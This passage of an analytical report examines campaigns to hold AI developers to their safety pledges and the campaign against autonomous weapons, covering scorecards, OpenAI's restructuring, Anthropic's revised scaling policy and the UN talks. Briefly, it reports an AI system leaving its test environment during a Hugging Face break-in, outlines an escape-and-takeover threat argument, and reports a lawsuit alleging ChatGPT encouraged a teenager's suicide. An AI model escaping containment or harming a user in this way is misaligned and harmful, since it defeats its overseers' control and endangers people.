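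PauseAI's other complaint was that Google published its first safety report almost a month after release. The group describes this as a breach of the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment. That is a fair description, since the companies promised to do the assessment by then but did not promise to publish it by then. The gap was 22 days, so the letter's phrase "a month later" is a small exaggeration.

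Google replied the same day. A spokesperson said that the company was keeping its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

The campaign got an answer that reporters had failed to get in April. But Google also told the press that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. This weakened its defence on the other complaint, because a test after release cannot inform the decision to release. The statement Nolan quotes did not address the demands for a definition of deployment and a timetable.

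Some people who follow safety policies closely thought PauseAI had picked the wrong target. They ranked Google third or better among developers at publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

Campaigners still had good reasons to choose Google. DeepMind is the only leading developer with its headquarters in Britain, so British legislators had more influence over it than over Meta. It also had a good reputation to lose.

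The critics made a better point about timing, arguing that much of the danger arises while a company uses a powerful model internally, before the public sees it. The Seoul text would have supported a wider demand, because in it the companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle".

### Scoring the companies

Campaigners can use a scorecard to compare many companies. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit in San Francisco, graded all 16 of the original Seoul signatories on whether they had published the promised frameworks by 10 February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, counts six companies that fully met the commitment, four that partly met it and six that fell short.

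The Midas Project (2025) gave six companies an F and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. Even companies that met the commitment got mediocre marks, mainly because their thresholds were vague. By August 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, including Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16 signatories.

Academics have tested an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that use the pledges' wording.

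A company got a point on an indicator only if it had itself published adequate evidence by the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the others.

OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero in that category.

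Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because they also report that none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds, so the average can be at most 20.8%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep some security details private. The scoring was also generous in places. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many because they did not make any. A campaigner could accurately say that OpenAI had shown no public evidence on five of 30 points, but not that it had broken five promises.

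The Future of Life Institute published the newest scores in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds.

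Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute campaigns for a prohibition, and it says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own Statement on Superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the body that publishes the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders are prominent advocates with serious worries about advanced AI. It also reports that Mistral, whose models anyone can download and adapt, thinks the index penalises companies that leave safety controls to their customers.

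Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the growing number of companies answering its survey "shows that they care". Five of nine companies answered this time, but *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight answered for the previous edition, so participation has not grown since then. Filling in a survey is also much easier than keeping a pledge to pause.

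| Scorecard | Companies | What it measures | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | 16 | Whether each published the framework promised in Seoul | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 White House pledges | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Safety practices in general, including pledges | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

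### OpenAI's founding purpose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding legal document, it committed to developing AI for the public benefit and not for anyone's private gain. American law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose. State attorneys general can sue if its directors divert those assets, but members of the public generally cannot. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

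In its better-known Charter, a separate statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building human-level AI first. No other leading developer seems to have come as close to promising to stop competing. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and the charter has no clear legal force.

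In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a company that the non-profit would no longer control. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had already sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. OpenAI replied that he wanted to weaken a competitor to his own AI company. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the plan while the case went on.

Other opponents went to the attorneys general. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", asking them to stop the conversion. A coalition of California charities lobbied them too. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI's own explanation is better evidence of influence than most campaigns get, though a company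 may prefer to credit civic leaders when it actually fears a lawsuit.

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, with Musk's suit still pending. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the new company and the right to appoint its directors. The attorneys general did not object, but they obtained conditions under which the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model and the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety questions.

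Campaigners lost the fight over the profit-making structure of OpenAI, a leading developer, but they gained a legal basis for stopping a release there, which no summit has produced. Its weakness is that the people who can stop a release belong to OpenAI's own foundation, and most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

During its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project, demanding documents about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Small groups may hesitate to cite a company's charter against it if they might have to pay lawyers to answer such demands.

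### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the best-known company framework, partly because Anthropic promised in it to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this promise. Anthropic would now consider delaying development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

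Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, and the campaigns partly accept it when they ask for a treaty. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. If the pledge held only until it became hard to keep, it was of little use to anyone who had relied on it. The institute's graders called the changes at Anthropic and its rivals "moving goalposts", and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse its changes.

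The new policy is also hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But the signatories also agreed that their approaches might change if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic did explain. A careful campaigner would therefore ask all four companies whether they still consider themselves bound by paragraph IV, rather than call the new policy a clear breach.

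Three days after the rewrite, Anthropic gave up the Pentagon's business to keep its limits on military use, so some of its promises are stronger than others. The company may have found it easier to keep a limit on a customer's conduct than one on its own growth.

AI companies have also paused work without having promised to. OpenAI halted training in September 2026 and Anthropic delayed its next model, both after that summer's break-ins, which probably influenced the two decisions more than any pledge did.

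### When the law makes a framework binding

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the main penalty is being publicly found to have broken the law.

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI treated as high-risk for cyberattacks, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could publicise its complaint, but only the attorney general can bring a case.

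California's SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with the law, and its scaling policy remains voluntary. A company can therefore keep its ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Campaigners who want binding limits need the legislature to set some of the framework's content, because otherwise the law gives companies a reason to promise less.

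### The White House accord and OpenAI's limits

The most recent pledge to a government is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of control in the one-page text:

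1. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everything and receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

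Campaigners can still use the accord to check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee. Much of what companies promised the White House in 2023 could not be checked with a simple yes or no. But the accord sets no deadline for either step and no threshold at which anyone would stop. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, so a scorecard based on the accord would leave out two of the largest companies in the business.

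Two months later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI published a proposal that went further, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and Brockman propose limits, rising over time, on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

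OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model on average gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is about 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A lower figure means a better model. Perplexity is attractive for setting thresholds because it is a number. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures, which help its competitors.

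Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although later training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. A limit set at GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Developers also split text into different units, which makes their scores hard to compare.

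Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, calls OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). This seems a little harsh, since a duty to prove safeguards would be a real limit if somebody other than the developer judged the proof. But OpenAI has not said who would judge it or where the first threshold lies, and Altman describes the proposal as "a high-level idea". TechRadar contrasts OpenAI's rising limits with Bernie Sanders's bill, which would prohibit superintelligence permanently.

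The most quotable line for campaigners is OpenAI's statement, reported by NDTV Profit, that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. Campaigners could ask OpenAI what evidence would convince it that it could not build superintelligence safely.

### Companies that promise nothing

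Holding companies to their promises can put more pressure on those that make promises than on those that don't. PauseAI targeted Google while other companies were disclosing less. Nobody could accuse DeepSeek of dropping a pause pledge, because it never made one. Executives who see this may conclude that vague promises are safest, and the accord's lack of thresholds would suit a company that thought so.

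Campaigners would reply that a promise nobody checks is worth nothing, and that companies benefit as soon as they sign, because their reputation improves and governments may decide that they don't need a law yet. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people paid almost no attention to what company safety policies said or whether the companies followed them. In those conditions, a careless company can get as much credit as a careful one.

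The scorecards suggest that the problem is smaller than it looks, at least when the grader holds every company to the same standard. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework even after the company dropped its pause pledge, and gave an F to DeepSeek, which has published no framework. In Wang and colleagues' study, the companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed two months later. Companies that promise more tend to score better in these comparisons, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

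The objection is much stronger against a campaign that targets a single promise, as PauseAI's did. Such a campaign could reduce the unfairness by publishing, alongside its accusation, what the target's rivals have disclosed. Only a law that applies to every developer would remove the unfairness, and campaigners can use broken pledges as evidence that such a law is needed. PauseAI gave this as one of its reasons for pursuing Google.

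### Verdict

| Form of accountability politics | Who has done it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Letter quoting a company's pledge to governments | PauseAI, against Google DeepMind | Used |
| Scorecard of companies' promises and practices | Future of Life Institute; also The Midas Project and academics | Used |
| Appeal to courts or attorneys general over a founding purpose | Musk, former OpenAI employees, charities | Used by others |
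| Complaint that a company broke a framework the law makes binding | The Midas Project | Used by others |

PauseAI's letter counts here, though it asked only for transparency, because the group campaigns for a pause and made specific requests of a named company. The institute's index counts because the institute also seeks a ban on superintelligence and uses the index to ask Anthropic and Google DeepMind by name to restore their pause commitments.

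The conclusion about founding purposes would change if a prohibition campaign asked the attorneys general of Delaware or California to make OpenAI's safety committee block a particular model. That request would be unusually well founded, since the committee already has the power to block a model.

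## The campaign against autonomous weapons as a test of all four tactics

Stop Killer Robots is the only AI prohibition campaign old enough to have a long diplomatic record. It took much of its method from the campaign that won a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Human Rights Watch, a research and advocacy group, helped found both campaigns.

### The model: landmines

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and practised information politics by counting victims. According to E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War*, a student essay that sorts the campaign's work by Keck and Sikkink's tactics, campaigners found that mines killed or badly injured up to 26,000 civilians a year. One Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb, compared with one American in 22,000. The US State Department raised its own estimate from 150 victims a week in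 1993 to more than 500 a week in 1994. Five hundred a week is 26,000 a year, so campaigners and officials were probably repeating the same estimate, and neither figure is independent evidence for the other.

Survivors and celebrities supplied the symbolic politics. People who had lost legs to mines lobbied diplomats in person, and in January 1997 Princess Diana walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize that October. The essay credits the prize with moving reluctant governments, but it can only have helped persuade some of them to sign the treaty, because negotiators had settled the text in September.

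The campaign to ban landmines got its leverage from sympathetic states. In May 1996 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, tightened its rules on mines but could not agree on a ban, because the convention works by consensus. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to sign a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The conference that drafted the treaty in Oslo could make decisions by a two-thirds vote. The US pulled out when the others refused to exempt its mines in Korea, and 122 countries signed the treaty that December.

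Campaigners practiced accountability politics by citing the laws of war. Governments had already agreed that armies must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not cause needless suffering, and a buried mine explodes under anyone who steps on it. Bill Clinton had also called for the eventual elimination of landmines in a 1994 speech to the UN, so American campaigners could hold him to that, although he never signed the treaty.

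### Thirteen years of Stop Killer Robots

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, five months before the coalition's public launch in London. *Losing Humanity* asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the weapons could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers and that courts would struggle to hold anybody responsible for unlawful killings. Nobody had yet used such weapons, so the report relied on legal reasoning and forecasts, whereas the landmine campaign had hospital records.

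Evidence of use has grown slowly since then. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that drones able to attack without a link to their operator had hunted retreating fighters there, but it did not say whether they had killed anyone. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that by November 2026 activists were claiming that armed drones had struck targets independently in some conflicts, but adds that no army has deployed such weapons widely. The UN's own news service had gone much further in July, writing that killer robots "are already the norm" on the battlefield, in an article that appears as Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). A campaigner could not persuade a defence ministry with that claim.

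The campaign's symbols have had to depict the future. A friendly robot handed out leaflets in Parliament Square at the 2013 launch. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, showed swarms of tiny drones murdering students, and campaigners screened it for diplomats in Geneva. Paul Scharre, who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected that armies would soon find defences against such swarms. Stop Killer Robots made a documentary, *Immoral Code*, in 2022, and has run an art contest for young people called Future 2045. Such work reaches people who would not read a legal report. Landmine survivors, by contrast, could tell diplomats what had already happened to them, so their accounts could not be dismissed as science fiction.

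For leverage, the campaign recruited smaller states to press the military powers. According to SGI, a Buddhist organisation, 15 states endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons at a conference it ran with Stop Killer Robots and Caribbean governments in September 2023. More than 30 countries had endorsed a similar text in Belén, Costa Rica, that February. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, explains that campaigners and sympathetic governments then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where the majority decides, after the United States and Russia had blocked them under the convention's consensus rule.

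The campaign also approached companies. In 2014 the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics promised not to build killer robots. Stop Killer Robots wrote to Google's leaders in 2018, when staff were protesting against the company's work on Pentagon drone footage. That June Google pledged not to design AI for weapons, probably more because of the staff protest than the letter. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

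Accountability politics has again relied on the laws of war, and on governments' own statements. In 2020 Human Rights Watch published a review of the positions that 97 countries had taken since 2013, and counted 30 that wanted a ban. Campaigners can quote such statements back to the governments that made them. At a UN vote in 2023, for example, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

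The laws of war have been less useful to campaigners than they were against mines. Every government in the talks accepts that those laws apply to autonomous weapons, and opponents of a treaty, including the US and Russia, conclude that no new law is necessary. Campaigners therefore have to show that a weapon should be prohibited even if it might comply with existing law, which is a much harder case to make.

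### The votes in New York

The General Assembly votes on disarmament twice, first in a committee of all members and then in a full session. These are the votes on autonomous weapons, in the order for, against and abstaining. A dash means no reliable figure is available.

| Year | Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
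| 2026 | 163 for | — |

About nine in ten of the states that voted in the full Assembly supported each resolution, but they were not voting for a ban. Stop Killer Robots announced the first committee vote under the headline *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Those states had stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges the weapons raise, a position that a government building them could also support.

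The votes did produce more discussion. The Secretary-General's report of August 2024 drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that the Assembly called that December for informal talks in New York the following year. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. These talks are a third-stage result on Keck and Sikkink's scale because they gave a voice to countries that had never joined the convention.

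In the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the convention's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances, a sentence that arms manufacturers could quote as easily as campaigners could quote the rest. The Red Cross interpreted the 2026 vote as a call by 163 states to negotiate.

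### The talks in Geneva

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in May 2014 and set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In November 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), they asked the group to agree by consensus on what an instrument might contain, "without prejudging its nature". This wording let opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there should be one.

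In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended that governments conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and in October of that year he and the president of the Red Cross made the call jointly. Later accounts of the deadline differ. The Los Angeles Times article describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said he had wanted them finished by then. Governments accepted neither version, nor did they accept the Global Call's deadline.

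The expert group finished its work in early September 2026. Opposition from the US and Russia had made diplomats doubt that it would agree on anything (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). But nearly 130 countries approved a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, 2026, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*), though they left its legal form open.

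The convention's members had to settle the legal form at their five-yearly review conference. On 12 November Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked them to negotiate a new protocol within one year. The protocol would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The three groups cited the experts' text, which governments had just agreed to, as a basis for the negotiations.

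The 128 members met from 16 to 20 November, and the talks ran through the night into the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Russia dragged out the discussion, and the US would not support binding rules either, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays The Guardian's reporting.

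In the end, members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

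Both reactions are fair. Governments have moved from collecting elements of an instrument to drafting one, and nobody has ruled out a protocol. But the date has slipped to 2028, and the rule that stopped a treaty in 2026 will still apply then. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, according to LB.ua. Under the two-thirds rule used at Oslo, 86 of the convention's 128 members could have adopted one.

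Ukraine, whose army relies on increasingly autonomous drones, was among the states that backed a protocol or were open to one. This is some evidence that a country can need such weapons and still want rules for them.

### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. They argue that a strategy modelled on those campaigns is unlikely to work because it does not suit autonomous weapons.

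The blinding laser is the nearest precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it. The Red Cross held expert meetings on it from 1989, Sweden pressed for a ban, and Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes in 1995. That October the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. They adopted it by consensus, in the same forum that has failed to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons.

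| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a treaty has to define | An object | A device built for one kind of injury | A way of using many different weapons |
| Harm when the campaign began | Thousands of victims a year | Almost none, but easy to imagine | None documented |
| Value to armies | Disputed, even by retired generals | Small | Large, and growing |
| Result | Treaty in 1997, without the US, Russia or China | Protocol in 1995 | None so far |

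Rosert and Sauer's central point, which concerns the first row, is that autonomy is a function, meaning a division of work between a person and a machine. Engineers can add it to a drone, a tank or a missile, perhaps by changing only the software. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a system is autonomous. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) points out that the Israeli army's reported systems Lavender and The Gospel produce lists of suspected people and targets in Gaza but do not attack on their own. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover them.

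Rosert and Sauer doubt the argument that autonomous weapons are illegal because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Mines will never be able to tell the difference, but recognition software improves, and each improvement weakens the campaign's case. They would rather base the case on ethics, arguing that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity however accurate the machine is. They also want the campaign to call for a duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

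The campaign's demands show that it had largely accepted the advice about human control, though it kept a name that suggests a kind of machine. Article 36, a British member of the coalition, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. By late 2019, the coalition wanted a treaty built on a general duty to keep such control, with specific prohibitions under that duty. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch argued that negotiators need not copy any single treaty, because each provision they need already has a precedent in international law.

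The events of 2026 count partly against Rosert and Sauer's argument. Governments agreed on a definition in September, which should not have happened if the campaign's target were indefinable. The talks stalled in November over whether the rules would be binding, and different arguments from campaigners seem unlikely to have changed Russia's mind. The third row of the table seems to explain the failure better than the first. Still, governments may have agreed in September only because the text committed them to nothing, and the definition may cause trouble once a treaty depends on it.

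### The nine-country survey

Public opinion is another test of whether the campaign chose the right target. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people that the polling firm Ipsos conducted in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

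The survey covered six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, the AI either gave advice, acted with a human in the loop, or acted alone. Support was always higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the AI did more. In all nine countries, people supported fully autonomous lethal force least.

The researchers then looked for what predicted support across the six uses:

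- **Seeing AI as beneficial** was the strongest predictor of support.
- **Hawkish views** on the use of military force came next.
- **Principled opposition to machines that decide to kill** mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force and had little influence on the other five uses.
- **Seeing AI as risky** went with more support, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive.

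These results suggest that the campaign chose its demand well, since the demand covers the use that people in every country like least. They also suggest that the campaign would struggle to extend the demand to target-selection software, which most respondents do not seem to see as a milder form of the same wrong.

The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous and therefore necessary, presumably because an enemy may have it too. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show which belief came first. Still, voters frightened by a campaign may want their own side to have the weapon.

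### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The weapons campaign's most transferable lesson is about venues. Campaigners can win a General Assembly resolution, which the Global Call's organisers also hope for, even three years running, but it restrains nobody. The next step takes a long time when the states that build the technology can veto it. A group of willing states could move much faster, as the Ottawa group did, though a ban on superintelligence would still need the US and China.

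Rosert and Sauer's warning about definitions applies even more strongly to general-purpose AI. "Superintelligence" is a level of ability that developers might reach by several routes, so a treaty could not list the forbidden products. The Statement on Superintelligence partly avoids this problem because its ban would last until scientists agree that developers can keep control. This duty to prove control resembles the duty of human control that Stop Killer Robots settled on. With weapons, a soldier can meet the duty by making the decision himself, but nobody knows how to meet it for a system more capable than its supervisors.

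Campaigners against general-purpose AI lack much of what helped the weapons campaign. The weapons campaign could rely on laws of war that nearly every government accepts, and on the Red Cross, which governments trust to interpret them. Campaigners against general-purpose AI have no comparable body of law or institution to interpret it.

Campaigns to prohibit frontier AI have some advantages over the campaign against autonomous weapons. Governments buy autonomous weapons and would also have to ban them, whereas most frontier AI comes from a few companies that depend on investors, staff and the public. Verification is probably easier too, because a large training run needs a data centre full of specialised chips, whereas an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software will wait for permission to fire.

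The attitude of armies may matter most. Governments gave up blinding lasers easily because few generals wanted them. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that several armies now consider essential, and campaigners against superintelligence face governments that increasingly see AI the same way.

### Verdict

Stop Killer Robots and its members have used all four tactics to ask governments for a prohibition.

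| Tactic | Clearest case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Information politics | *Losing Humanity*, 2012 | Used |
| Symbolic politics | *Slaughterbots* screened for diplomats, 2017 | Used |
| Moral leverage | Caribbean governments recruited to press for a treaty, 2023 | Used |
| Material leverage | The EU's defence fund, which since 2021 has refused to pay for lethal weapons without meaningful human control | Used by others |
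| Accountability politics | The experts' agreed text cited in the demand for a protocol, November 2026 | Used |

Material leverage would count as used if a member of the coalition publicly asked an arms company's lenders or customers to withhold money until it stopped developing autonomous weapons. The Dutch peace group PAX, a coalition member, has published surveys of arms companies' work on autonomy since 2019, so it would already know which companies to name.

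## Whether the tactics work and how they interfere with each other

Campaigners against landmines won a treaty in five years, while Stop Killer Robots has used all four tactics for thirteen years without winning one. Keck and Sikkink would not blame the tactics alone. They argue that a campaign's chances also depend on the issue, the network and the target, and their conditions for success amount to three premises:

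1. **Harm.** Somebody is hurting identifiable, vulnerable people, and the causal chain from the culprit to the victims is short.
2. **Network.** The campaign has many member groups, which know each other well and exchange reliable information.
3. **Target.** The target cares about its reputation, or somebody can make it pay.

Keck and Sikkink drew these conditions from their own cases and offered them as tendencies. A campaign that meets all three conditions has a good chance of success but can still fail.

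### Three AI issues under the same test

| Premise | Sexual images of children | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | True | Partly true | False so far |
| Network | True | True | Partly true |
| Target | True of companies, not of anonymous users | True of many governments, not of the main military powers | True of some companies, not of the Trump administration |

AI-made sexual images of children fit the conditions best. Some are altered photographs of real children, so there is an identifiable victim, a user who requested the image and a company that supplied the tool. Child-protection charities, hotlines and police forces were exchanging information about sexual images of children long before AI could make them.

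In January 2026 users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that in eleven days Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and X restricted the feature within weeks.

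The campaigners also had an existing taboo and laws behind them. Britain had announced in February 2025 that it would go further and outlaw AI tools designed to make such images. The campaign has less power over individual users, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no reputation to protect and may never face a regulator.

The best-documented cases of military AI, such as the targeting software reportedly used in Gaza, fall outside the proposed ban on autonomous weapons. Campaigners who tell the victims' stories therefore have to widen their demand, and the nine-country survey suggests that fewer people would support a wider demand.

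The argument for banning superintelligence fails at the premise about harm. An advocate has to show that developers will build a far stronger model, that it will pursue goals nobody intended, that it will escape control, and that people will be unable to recover. A listener who rejects any one step can reject the conclusion. The network campaigning for the ban is close-knit but young, and most of its leading groups are British or American.

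### How campaigns repair the argument

Campaigners against superintelligence often cite a present harm because the danger they warn about has no victims yet. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI denied responsibility. Such a case has a named victim and a very short causal chain, but age checks or liability rules might prevent the next one without a ban on superintelligence. To use it as an argument for a ban, campaigners also have to argue that the same race between companies causes both dangers. The lawsuit gives this some support, since the Raines also alleged that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to release the model sooner. A court has to decide whether that is true, and even if it is, a chatbot that harms a teenager is very different from one that escapes human control.

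The break-in at Hugging Face shortened the causal chain, because people no longer have to imagine an AI system leaving its test environment. But the victim was a company, which few people would call vulnerable.

Some campaigners argue from principle rather than citing victims. Stop Killer Robots can say that a machine should never decide to kill, and the organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence can say that nobody may gamble with the public's lives without its consent. The consent argument is probably the stronger of the two for superintelligence, because even someone who puts the risk at only 1% can accept the argument.

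New norms also do better when campaigners can attach them to old ones, which the political scientist Richard Price calls grafting. Governments quickly accepted new rules against extrajudicial killings because they had already agreed to the human rights standards those rules were based on. Campaigners against superintelligence have less of an existing norm to build on, since the nuclear inspections they cite are a precedent for enforcement more than for the principle behind a ban.

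### What researchers know about earlier campaigns

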